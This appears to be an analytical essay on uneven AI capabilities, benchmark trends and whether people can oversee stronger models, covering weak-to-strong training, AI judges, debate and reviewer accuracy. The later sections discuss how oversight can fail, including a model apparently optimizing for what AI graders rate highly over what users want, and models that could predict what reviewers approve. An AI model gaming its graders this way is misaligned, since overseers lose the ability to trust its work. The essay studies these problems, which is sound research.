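Two models that each get 80% on a test with four options would agree on 65% of the questions by chance. If they agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.42. Two models that each get 95% would agree on 90% by chance, so if they agree on 92%, their similarity is only 0.17. The full version of the measure also uses the probability each model assigned to each option.

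Goel and colleagues applied the measure to more than a hundred models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. This may be because developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. Some of the trend could also come from the questions that capable models still miss, which may be unusually misleading or have a wrong answer in the key. If the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are marked as making the same mistake.

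The overlap affects AI oversight. When models judged other models' answers, they gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for each model's accuracy. A large model trained on a small model's labels also gained more when the two knew different things.

A small model adds less to a large one when both make the same mistakes. Suppose a large model gets 90 of 100 questions right and a small one gets 60. If their mistakes were independent, the small model would correctly answer about six of the ten questions that the large one missed. If most of those ten are hard for every model, it might get only one or two right. To find out whether a person would get more of them right, researchers have to compare people and models question by question.

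### How close small models come to being uniformly weaker

Strictly, a small model is uniformly weaker than a large one only if it never beats the large one on any task, and a single prize-winning task from the inverse-scaling contest is a counterexample. "Uniformly weaker" is still a very good approximation for two general models of the same family when one was trained with far more computation. It is a poor approximation for two models of similar strength from different developers, because the higher scorer often changes from one benchmark to another, and it does not fit a specialized model on its own subject.

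The description fits a person less well than it fits a small general model. The clearest comparison so far of people, small models and large models comes from the ARC-AGI-3 games, where the average human tester seems to be far ahead of small models but behind the best large ones. For most other abilities, no one has given all three the same broad set of questions. The benchmark collection that Prunty and colleagues annotated would be a reasonable place to start. It has too many questions for one person to finish, but a group could divide them up.

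## Whether the gaps close as models improve

Large general models beat small ones at nearly everything, and many human leads over AI have already disappeared. Within about a year, the best models passed the average tester on ARC-AGI-2 and matched professionals on GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work. But a new model usually differs from the last one in several ways at once, and few studies show which difference closed a gap. If size alone is enough, training larger models should eventually close the remaining gaps without targeted work, but if special training is needed, they will close only on the tasks developers train for.

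### Four causes of a closing gap

A gap can close because a developer uses more computation in training, finds better methods, or trains the model on the particular skill, or because someone gives the model a better harness. These causes overlap. For example, models that reason at length before answering result from a better method, but they also use more computation on each answer.

To separate the causes, researchers have to hold most things fixed and change one. Some of the comparisons in earlier sections come close to this:

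| Comparison | What stays roughly the same | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Larger and smaller models from one family | Developer and methods | Training computation |
| Qwen 3-VL on clocks, with and without long reasoning | Underlying model | A method |
| Models before and after training on 5,000 clock images | Underlying model | Training aimed at one skill |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses | Model and games | Harness |
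| Best scores on ARC, ClockBench or METR's tasks over time | The test | None of the four |

Most of the evidence people cite falls in the last row. It shows that later models do better, but not that larger models do.

The best evidence on scale is the 2024 study by Ruan and colleagues, which found that each tenfold increase in training computation raised a model family's general capability by about the same amount. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) similarly describes six years in which capability rose predictably with computation and data, and abilities that one generation lacked appeared in the next. It concludes that researchers should retest every failure on each new model. Neither work measures people on the same scale as models, so neither shows on how many tasks a larger model would catch up with people. In the inverse-scaling contest, larger models did worse on a few tasks.

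The effect of a harness is easier to isolate. According to the newsletter thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% in the Standard harness. GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the Standard harness in September. Switching harness therefore added about 30 points, compared with about eight from using the newer model in the Standard harness.

Separating the effect of more computation from that of better methods is harder, even for a company with full records. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration in Anthropic's internal capability index since October 2025. Naam contrasts this with an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. OpenAI has the same difficulty with its own records. Its researchers ran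 more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, as they adopted coding agents, but the company's supply of computation had also grown a lot.

*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives a reason to expect some skills to lag under general training. It treats training as a limited total of small adjustments to the model. Skills that depend on the dominant features of the training goal get most of the adjustments, and others get few. Because the total is fixed, balancing the skills involves a tradeoff, which changes when skills share internal machinery. Larger training runs allow more total adjustment, so under this theory scale could improve every skill, but there is no reason to expect equal gains.

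A model may learn a skill unevenly even when its training goal requires that skill. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) studies this in an artificial task with two layers. The first layer computes five sums from a board of records. The second uses the category of the first sum and a setting carried over from earlier boards to determine the odds for the next board. A network that learned the second layer learned the first unevenly, which partly explained its failures. The task is tiny, but researchers know its intermediate steps, which they rarely do for a frontier model. If large models behave the same way, rewarding them for good final results may leave some intermediate steps weak.

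### How fast some gaps have closed

Percentage points are a poor measure of speed because they mean different things at different levels. A rise from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a model's failures, while a rise from 94% to 99% removes five-sixths of them. Statisticians often use log-odds instead. For a success rate p, this is

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

It is zero at 50%, negative below that and positive above it.

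On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the best general models went from 3.0% to 92.5% in 14 months, a log-odds gain of about 0.43 a month. On OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks, agents went from 23% to 46% in seven months, a log-odds gain of about 0.15 a month. By this measure, the puzzle scores improved almost three times as fast.

The same calculation for other scores gives a wide range:

| Test | Earlier score | Later score | Months | Log-odds gain per month | Human score |
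|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 0.50% | 70.3% | 8 | 0.77 | 48% (OpenAI's estimate) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% | 92.5% | 14 | 0.43 | about 60% |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% | 15.8% | about 8 | 0.25 | not measured |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 7 | 0.18 | not measured |
| Reading clocks | 18.9% | 66.7% | 12 | 0.18 | about 90% |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 7 | 0.15 | not measured |

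For clocks, the earlier score is the one from ClockBench's later leaderboard.

The speeds depend a lot on the start and end dates. Between July and November 2026, the best ARC-AGI-2 score rose only from 92.5% to 95.8%, or about 0.15 a month, the same speed as on the two-to-four-hour research tasks. A few results can also change a speed calculated from a very low score. The first result on the Remote Labor Index was six successful projects out of 240, and two more successes would have lowered the speed from 0.25 to 0.21.

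The mix of OpenAI's tasks may also have changed, a caveat that Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) attributes to the company. The ARC and clock scores at least come from the same kind of puzzle or clock throughout.

### Why the speeds are only suggestive

The researcher Gregory Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, so none can support conclusions like the one a reader might draw from the table, that AI is learning to solve puzzles three times as fast as it is learning to do research. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody has shown that one unit of log-odds, or one point on a test, is always the same amount of improvement in ability.

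The size of the lead depends on the scale, even for the same four scores. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 improved 1.9 times as fast as those on the research tasks in percentage points, 2.9 times as fast in log-odds, and 3.6 times as fast when measured by how quickly the failure rate halved. All three scales put the scores in the same order, and the data give no reason to prefer one scale over another.

Tests also differ in how sharply they separate weak models from strong ones. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses a formula of roughly this form for a model of capability C on a test of difficulty D:

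L = α(C − D)

A gain in log-odds is α times the gain in capability. The number α is large if most questions on the test are about equally hard, because a small improvement then lets a model answer many more of them, and small if the questions range from trivial to nearly impossible. If α were 2.9 times as large for ARC-AGI-2 as for OpenAI's research tasks, the two speeds of 0.43 and 0.15 would represent the same growth in capability.

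Measures of general progress have been fairly steady compared with the speeds in the table, which differ by a factor of five. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI puts the pace since late 2024 at 14 points a year.

The index cannot settle the matter, though, because its units depend on the assumption that every test follows a curve of the same shape. Lewis also suspects that changes in the tests explain some of the apparent acceleration in 2024. Developers introduced reasoning models around when many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared. Those tests suited the new models and separated them more sharply, so steady progress could have looked like acceleration.

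His objection applies much more to the size of a change than to its direction. If people score 60% on a test and a model improves from 40% to 80%, the model has passed them on any scale that keeps the scores in order. We can therefore be fairly confident that a gap on a given test has closed, but much less confident about how fast it closed.

### Gans's model of denser knowledge

The economist Joshua Gans has worked out how an AI model could keep improving and still seem just as uneven. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, each task is a point on a line, and the correct answer is a number that wanders at random as one moves along the line. The AI has the correct answer at randomly scattered points, with an average of λ per unit of length. For any other task, it estimates the answer by drawing a straight line between the nearest known answers on either side.

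If a task lies a distance a from the known point on one side and b from the one on the other, the expected squared error is

ab / (a + b)

The error is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap, where it is 2 for a gap of length 8 (4 × 4 / 8) and 0.5 for a gap of length 2. Averaged over a whole gap, the error is one-sixth of the gap's length.

Users encounter wide gaps more often than the number of such gaps would suggest, because wide gaps contain more tasks. Gans compares the AI's knowledge to a bridge with one span of two metres and another of eight. The average span is five metres, but someone crossing the bridge covers 80% of the distance on the longer span, so the span they are on averages 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). The effect is stronger when the points are randomly scattered: the average gap has length 1/λ, but the gap containing a task averages 2/λ. Since the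 error averages one-sixth of the gap's length, the average error over all tasks is 1/(3λ).

Gans treats scaling as an increase in λ. Doubling the number of known points halves the average error. The spans of the bridge shrink to one metre and four metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the crossing on the longer one. When the points are random, the standard deviation of the gap lengths always equals their average, so the errors keep the same spread relative to their average as λ grows.

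Gans uses this result to explain why surprising failures continue while benchmark scores rise. It does not follow that human leads continue. A person's error on a task stays where it was when the AI improves, so the relevant question is how often the AI exceeds a fixed level of error. Working this out from Gans's assumptions gives very different answers for relative and fixed levels:

| | Original knowledge | Twice as many known points |
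|---|---|---|
| Average error | 1/(3λ) | 1/(6λ) |
| Tasks with over three times the current average error | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Tasks with over three times the original average error | 3.8% | 0.09% |

Suppose people's error on every task is three times the AI's original average error. Doubling the AI's knowledge would then reduce the share of tasks on which people do better from about one in 26 to about one in 1,100, even though the AI's relative unevenness would stay the same.

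Users might still notice as many failures as before, because they can give a better AI work that tolerates less error. In Gans's model, the share of unacceptable answers depends on λ multiplied by the error the work can tolerate. If the AI's knowledge doubles, doubling λ, but users start giving it tasks that tolerate half as much error, that share stays the same.

Gans's model also suggests why training on particular weaknesses can be effective. If the known points were evenly spaced instead of random, the average error would be 1/(6λ), the same as if the AI had twice as many randomly placed points. In reality, some areas are much denser than others, and Gans notes that such differences would leave persistent hard regions even in a very large AI model. He does not fit his model to data, so it shows only what could happen if knowledge grew in this way. Real AI models may also learn general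 rules that cover a whole region at once.

### How the choice of tests distorts the trend

Test designers look for questions that current models get wrong, and this exaggerates both the gap and its later closing. As an extreme case, suppose a model answers each of 1,000 questions correctly 90% of the time, with its mistakes falling at random. A designer keeps the 100 questions it missed and reports that the model scores zero. The same model would get about 90% of them right on a second try, without having improved.

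Real mistakes are less random than that, and designers can avoid most of the problem by testing the models again after choosing the questions. A subtler bias remains because the questions are still selected for the weaknesses of a particular generation of models. OpenAI acknowledges "some selection against OpenAI internal models" in creating FrontierScience, its set of science questions written by olympiad medallists and researchers. The set may be easier for other companies' models, which have somewhat different weaknesses.

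Well-known tests are also biased towards gaps that are about to close. A test on which every model scores zero for years is of little use for comparing models, so test designers and AI developers have more reason to work on problems that the next generation of models might solve. Old tests that people still talk about are therefore likely to be ones on which models improved quickly. Abilities that seem out of reach for models, or that nobody knows how to grade, may never get a well-known test.

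A different selection effect makes unevenness look permanent. When models master one test, researchers look for another that the models fail. The ARC puzzles are now in their third version, and Alberto, in *GPT-6 Astra*, gives early 2027 as the date for the fourth. Suppose that people lead on 200 of 1,000 kinds of task and that half of the remaining leads disappear each year. After three years, only 25 would be left. But if each year's new test covered only tasks where people still led, models would score far below people on every new test, and someone who looked only at the launch results would see no progress.

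To avoid both effects, researchers would need to fix a broad list of tasks in advance, chosen without regard to what models can do, and count each year how many people still do better than models. No such count seems to exist, but there are hints in how hard test designers have to work to expose models' weaknesses. Humanity's First Exam needed a much stricter scoring rule to reveal weaknesses in the best models. The leading models scored very low, however, on office tests such as GDPx and AA-Briefcase, which used long assignments and scattered information. This suggests that human leads are getting harder to find with short, easy questions, but that long, messy work still reveals them.

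### Work that a program can check

Many researchers expect reinforcement learning to make progress fastest on verifiable tasks, where a program can tell success from failure. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. When a program can check the results, the developer can run enormous numbers of attempts without paying anyone to grade them.

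Test results often show the pattern this would produce. eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning* reports that GPT-5.2 solved 77% of FrontierScience's olympiad-style problems but only 25% of its open-ended research tasks. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* reports a similar contrast. On GPQA, a set of hard graduate-level science questions, models reached 93% in 2025, above the experts' 81.2%. On PaperArena, a test of research work, the best system scored 38.8%, compared with 83.5% for people with doctorates.

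However, these numbers show performance levels at one time, and the claim is about how fast performance improves. The open-ended tasks may also be longer or harder, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the lack of an automatic check. METR's finding that models are weaker at judgment than at coding also compares performance levels.

Some results don't fit the theory well. A program can easily check whether a model has read a clock correctly, but clock reading improved more slowly than scores on the Remote Labor Index, which depend on human evaluators. Perhaps developers saw little reason to train on clocks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 72% of requests to answer colleagues' technical questions, but only 29% of requests to build environments for training and testing models. Those environments should be at least as easy to check automatically as the answers. Automatic checking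 seems to give developers an opportunity to improve a skill, but they may not take it.

Naam points out that benchmark designers also favour verifiable tasks. Progress on less verifiable tasks could therefore be slower than the benchmarks suggest, or it could be fast but poorly measured.

The opposing view is that skills learned on verifiable tasks transfer to other work. Checking one's own steps, for instance, helps with both proofs and legal briefs. The strong correlations between benchmarks support this view, though most of those benchmarks are easy to grade. The best evidence comes from tests with human judges. On GDPval, models went from narrowly trailing human professionals to matching them in about five months, and on the Remote Labor Index the best score rose sixfold in less than a year. Developers may have trained on similar work, with people or other models as graders, so these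 gains do not prove transfer, but they show that models can improve quickly without an automatic check.

A newer test, TasteVal, is meant to measure judgment about research directly. thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored above the trend on it, but doubts the result means much. The test may mostly measure experimental design, critics have found serious problems with it, and some answers may have leaked.

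Forecasters have not settled the question either. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) ranks the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions about when AGI will arrive. It describes experiments, including a real café and shop whose AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The lack of a clean score makes such trials realistic, but it also makes it hard to compare models.

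### Gaps that seem to have reopened

A newer model can also be worse than its predecessor at something people do well. thezvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very intelligent but unwise, because it can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, a weakness that earlier models seemed to have overcome. The media company Every tried the model on its 30-person team's real work and called it a step back for writing. Every also found that the model stopped too soon when building software, and no one there who tried it switched back to it.

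OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims nearly the opposite, that the model's writing is more direct and specific than before. Users disagree as well, and several whom thezvi quotes praise the model's clear explanations. OpenAI also reports that the model's pass rate on a test of legal assignments was more than double Claude Fable 5.2's. The model scored 37.6%, about four times the previous best, on the alignment portion of GDPx, where it earned credit for asking permission before acting and protecting personal data.

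These reports do not show that a gap reopened. People with strong feelings about a new model are more likely to write about it, and a company's own launch tests are no more neutral. A better test would give the old and new models the same requests and have the people who wrote the requests choose between the results without knowing which model produced each one.

If the regression is real, the training may have rewarded the wrong thing. thezvi finds Astra very good at producing work that an AI grader would rate highly, which may differ from what the user intended. If developers use AI graders to train models on work that no simple program can check, scores could rise while the work gets less useful. In the Remote Labor Index, AI judges rated some models' work more than twice as highly as people did. OpenAI has not said that this happened with Astra, and it may have accepted some losses for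 other reasons, such as lower cost.

A regression in one company's model is not necessarily a regression for AI as a whole. Some users who dislike working with Astra directly have Claude give it instructions and check on it, so that Astra handles the hard technical problem and Claude works out what the user wants.

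## Whether people's remaining strengths help them oversee AI

Users who have Claude check GPT-6.2 Astra's work still need a way to tell whether Claude is right, and even if more models check one another, a person eventually has to decide whether to trust the result. Researchers often study this situation by having a small model stand in for that person. People have strengths that small models lack, but these help only if overseeing AI calls for them. The evidence is fairly encouraging for setting goals and judging open-ended work. It is less encouraging for catching a model's errors, because people often accept wrong answers from an AI that they would have avoided on their own.

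### Weak-to-strong training

Developers steer today's models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's behaviour and training strengthens whatever they rate highly. This works only while people can tell good behaviour from bad. If a future model writes a million lines of complicated code, people may be unable to tell whether it does what the user wanted or is safe to run. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, looked for a way to study this problem before such models existed. Working at OpenAI, they put a small model in the person's place:

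1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples.
2. They trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do.

The score is the share of the performance gap that the large model recovers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The supervisor is the small model, the student is the large model trained on the small model's labels, and the ceiling is a copy of the large model trained on correct answers. If the supervisor gets 60% of a test right, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered 15 of a possible 30 points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5.

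A student model can outdo its supervisor because the supervisor's labels only have to get it to use abilities it already has. For example, a model that can write complicated code can probably already distinguish, to some extent, code that follows the user's instructions from code that doesn't.

The experiments covered chess puzzles, 22 sets of language questions, and reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of ChatGPT's replies people prefer. On the language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers. But no method worked consistently in all three settings, and results were particularly poor for reward modelling. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly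 to superhuman models.

Computing the score also requires correct answers, which nobody would have for work that people cannot evaluate. The researchers consulted the correct answers many times while developing their methods, but they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks.

Later work examines why students outperform their supervisors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes theoretical results in which the student does better because it cannot reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, and gains more when the two models fit each other less closely. According to *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025), the student's performance drifts back towards the supervisor's unless something limits the training, because the student learns the supervisor's errors too.

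Other researchers have tried to work out which labels a student should trust. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) compares students that learned from all of a small model's solutions with students that learned from a selection. These are the students' accuracies on a reasoning test:

| Model that supplied the labels | All labels | Selected without an answer key | Only labels with correct final answers |
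|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 42.4% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Gemma 2B | 29.0% | 42.9% | 46.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3% | 66.0% | 67.6% |

Selecting labels without knowing the answers achieved 74% to 96% of the gain that an answer key would have brought. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) considers when a strong model should use weak labels at all.

Human overseers often work in groups, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) comes closest to that situation. It uses several small models to supervise a stronger student model. The supervisors are less reliable on examples unlike their training data. The student trains first on examples where the supervisors agree, then learns how much weight to give each one. It usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor, without being told which one that was. The student could still learn errors that all the supervisors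 shared, because its training starts with the answers they agree on.

### How a small model differs from a person

Weak-to-strong experiments assume that the large model could outperform the labeler at the task, which may be false when the labeler is a person. Suppose a person gets 85% on a visual task, the large model could reach at most 70% if trained on correct answers, and training on the person's labels brings it to 68%. The PGR is then (68 − 85) / (70 − 85), or 1.13, which is above the perfect score of 1 even though the model does worse than both the person and its own ceiling. On such a task there is no gap to recover, and an experiment that used a small model in place of the person would greatly underestimate how well the person can teach.

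Even a less accurate labeler can be useful if it knows different things. Goel and colleagues studied this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using 12 pairs of models and 15 of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues used. They ask how a student with 60% accuracy could learn from a teacher with 70% accuracy and reach 75%. If the two made independent mistakes, at least one of them would be right on 88% of the questions, which leaves room for the student to improve that much. People's mistakes probably overlap less with a large model's than a small model's do, so human labels would be more useful than their accuracy suggests. The experiment did not test this, and even its "strong" models had only seven to nine billion parameters.

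But real oversight may be harder than the experiment, because a large model has read an enormous amount of human writing and may be very good at predicting human mistakes. Burns and colleagues point out that their student may have been unfamiliar with the small model's mistakes, and so less likely to copy them. If students improve because they cannot reproduce the supervisor's errors, then a student that can predict exactly what a tired reviewer will approve is less likely to improve.

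Burns and colleagues also worry that their tasks made the large model's knowledge too easy to bring out, because its training data contained people's work on similar problems. A superhuman model's knowledge might come from patterns that no person wrote down, and weak labels might not bring it out as easily.

Being better than AI at reading clocks or folding jeans doesn't help people with either of these problems, because an overseer's work involves specifying the goal, judging the quality of open-ended work, spotting errors and knowing when to doubt an answer.

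### Specifying the goal

Margondai and colleagues divide what people commonly call judgment into two skills: knowing what to want and what would count as success, and being able to verify the result. They think people are much more likely to lose the second skill than the first through lack of practice.

People also have an advantage in setting goals, because clients have the final word on what they want, although a model can try to predict it. Even though experts could not follow the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, they could confirm that the formal statement meant what mathematicians intended. Anecdotal complaints that GPT-6.2 Astra misreads what its users want suggest that this strength still mattered in November 2026.

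However, overseers usually have to write their goals down, and AI judges may not apply the written rules as intended. In *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 5.5 to judge a reply to a parent who wanted to know whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The reply called melatonin generally safe, suggested trying it for a few weeks and did not mention a doctor. The judge found a violation when it was given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but not when it was given the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's rulebook for its models, which includes that rule.

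All the model judges Liao and colleagues tested became more inconsistent as the set of rules grew, almost always by becoming more lenient. Asking them to reason in a structured way did not reliably help, but further training and clearer rules did. Checking each rule separately would avoid the problem, but 1,000 rules would then require 1,000 checks for each reply.

Inconsistency does not show which judgment is wrong, because another rule may contain a legitimate exception. People might also become more lenient when applying a long rulebook. Testing whether people have an advantage here would require giving them the same replies and rules.

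### Judging open-ended work

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues compare people and models on tasks that matter for automating AI research and where the quality of the work is a matter of judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations that METR might use in its own research. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

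These results contrast with the same models' performance on tasks that a program can check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish some tasks that would take a person about a working week. It also reports progress on designing evaluations. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", after rating every model "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Apparently a design can come close to METR's standard, or just pass it, without being good enough to use.

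The evaluation result is hard to interpret without a human success rate. Faisal does not say how many designs the staff scored or whether any of them were written by people. Most of researchers' ideas for new tests may be unusable too. If one in 20 of the METR staff's own ideas were usable, there would be a 36% chance that 20 designs of the same quality were all unusable. The scorers worked for the organization that wanted the evaluations, so they were well placed to judge what it needed, but they may have favoured ideas that resembled their own.

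The philosophy task does have a human comparison, though Faisal doesn't give the size of the gap. This task may matter more for oversight because the model acts as a judge, as it would when reviewing another model's work. But philosophical arguments have no answer key. If judges were scored against other people's ratings of the same arguments, the human judges had an advantage, because they were trying to agree with people much like themselves.

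METR acknowledges that having only a few judgment tasks makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve at them. It also acknowledges that most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates. METR researcher Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but thought a fuller understanding would need much more work.

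Still, this is the best evidence that some human strengths are ones overseers need. Deciding what to test a model for is a central part of oversight, and METR's staff could tell that the designs the models produced were not good enough. Those staff are specialists, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary user could do the same.

A small model may be a particularly poor stand-in for a human supervisor in reward modelling, where the correct answer is whichever reply people prefer. Weak-to-strong training worked badly on this task, but a person who knows their own preferences is not a weak supervisor of it, at least for replies they can understand. For replies they cannot understand, such as a million lines of code, their position may be much closer to the small model's.

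### Is checking easier than doing?

Many plans for human oversight assume that evaluating work is easier than producing it. This is true of some problems. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 could take 23 divisions for someone who tries each prime number in turn, but checking the answer, 83 and 97, takes one multiplication. A person could check such answers from a model that is far better at finding them.

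For much of the work they review, overseers have to make sure that there are no serious errors anywhere. Showing that a program is safe, for example, means ruling out flaws in every part, because one flaw is enough to make it unsafe. That can take as long as writing the program, or longer for someone who doesn't know why the author made each choice. A researcher at Epoch AI who made about 40 comments on an AI-written article would rather have started again.

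Seeing an AI's answer can also make people worse at a problem they could have solved. In the experiment with management consultants, those who had GPT-4 got the business case wrong more often than those who worked without it. If checking GPT-4's answer had been easier for them than solving the case themselves, they should have done at least as well.

Wrong suggestions from AI can also mislead radiologists. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. More experienced radiologists resisted the wrong suggestions better, but their accuracy still fell.

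A better AI can make its reviewers less careful. In another experiment that Margondai and colleagues cite, recruiters with a high-quality AI reviewed résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. Someone who has seen many good recommendations has little reason to examine the next one closely. Research on vigilance similarly finds that the longer people monitor a system that rarely fails, the worse they get at it.

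Overseers can make themselves less likely to be swayed by an AI's wrong answer by forming their own view before they look at it. But then they have to do the task themselves, so checking the AI's answer saves them no work.

Help from other models is more promising. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them, so each has a reason to point out the other's errors. One study found that debate raised judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% when the debaters had information that the judges lacked. In a later study, the gains shrank or disappeared in other settings. Debate may therefore help more when the judge's main problem is not knowing where to look than when the judge sees all the evidence but cannot follow the argument.

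So the claim holds for work with a test that is easy to run and decisive, but it fails too often elsewhere to be the basis of a general plan. Governments have nevertheless relied on it. Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms and concluded that people are largely unable to do the oversight required, and that the policies can create a false sense of security.

### Knowing when to doubt

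An overseer who spots some errors may still do harm by rejecting good answers. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis, which Margondai and colleagues summarize, combined 106 experiments and 370 results on people working with AI. It measures effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their typical spread. The last column below converts each effect into the chance that a random result from a person working with AI beats a random one from the comparison group, assuming that scores follow bell curves of equal width.

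| Combination of person and AI, compared with | Hedges' g | Chance that the combination does better |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 67% |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | 44% |
| The better of the two, when that was the person | +0.46 | 63% |
| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 | 35% |

People who were stronger than the AI seem to have used it well. Their performance improved with its help, whereas averaging their answers with the AI's would have lowered it. When the AI was stronger, people usually made its results worse, though the combination could still do better than the person alone.

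Uneven capabilities complicate this finding. The meta-analysis compares the partners' performance over a whole experiment, but a model that outperforms a person on average might still do worse on a recognizable fifth of the cases. A person who intervened only in those cases would improve the result. The finding therefore supports giving each partner the tasks it does better, provided that someone knows which tasks those are.

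The results also varied widely, and an estimated 97.7% of that variation (I²) came from real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the averages predict little about any particular team. Most of the AI systems were simple classifiers that predate today's frontier models. Nobody randomly assigned people to be stronger or weaker than their AI, so experiments in which the person was stronger may have differed in other ways too.

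A small calculation shows why reviewers become less useful as AI improves. Let a be the share of answers that the AI gets right. Suppose that a reviewer corrects a share c of its wrong answers and spoils a share o of its right ones. The accuracy after review is

a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c

Reviewing helps only if (1 − a)c is greater than ao. For a reviewer who corrects half of the wrong answers and spoils 5% of the right ones, the results are:

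| AI alone | After review |
|---|---|
| 80% | 86% |
| 90% | 90.5% |
| 95% | 92.8% |
| 99% | 94.6% |

The reviewer has the same skill in every row. Review goes from helping to hurting because the AI makes fewer mistakes to correct and gives more right answers to change wrongly.

This is less discouraging if the reviewer can flag an answer for a second look instead of replacing it. At 99% accuracy, the same reviewer would raise about ten false alarms for every real error. That would be a poor use of time for restaurant recommendations but might be well worth it for the controls of a power station. Averages like those in the meta-analysis count all errors as equally serious, so they can hide the value of a reviewer who catches a rare but disastrous error.

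Margondai and colleagues list knowing when you are wrong as one of people's lasting advantages over AI. In the studies they cite, models' stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%, regardless of their accuracy. On one very hard exam in 2025, the typical gap between leading models' stated confidence and their accuracy was more than 70 percentage points. These studies predate the models of late 2026, whose stated confidence may match their accuracy better.

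But people can know their own limits without knowing a model's. The programmers in METR's first trial could forecast how long their tasks would take but not whether AI would help. In a 2024 experiment on diagnosis, physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians with GPT-4 evidently failed to take much of its good advice, whereas the radiologists who read mammograms took bad advice. More scepticism would therefore help an overseer in the radiologists' position but hurt one in the physicians'.

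### Persuasion and loss of practice

Overseers often depend on a model's explanation of its own work, and models have become very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

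AI's skill at persuasion removes an advantage that many people would have expected humans to keep, but its effect on oversight is less certain. A persuasive model may simply be good at explaining things, which helps an overseer when the result is correct. The danger is that it can argue just as well for a wrong result. Overseers also have a different task from people asked to donate money, because they know to look for errors. A direct test would have models defend both correct and incorrect work to professional reviewers, and measure how often the reviewers could tell the difference.

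Overseers may also lose skills they no longer practise. The most discussed evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopies by Budzyń and colleagues. After clinics began using AI routinely, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI, down from 28.4%. If using AI caused that decline, the doctors had become worse at the task they would have to take over if the AI failed.

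Critics have strong reasons to doubt that it did. The study observed ordinary practice, without assigning anyone to use AI, and covered only 19 doctors. The patients before and after the change differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths. Neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, though both probably would have if the doctors had lost skill. An earlier randomized trial had also found that this type of AI did not improve detection, which makes it less likely that doctors had come to depend on it.

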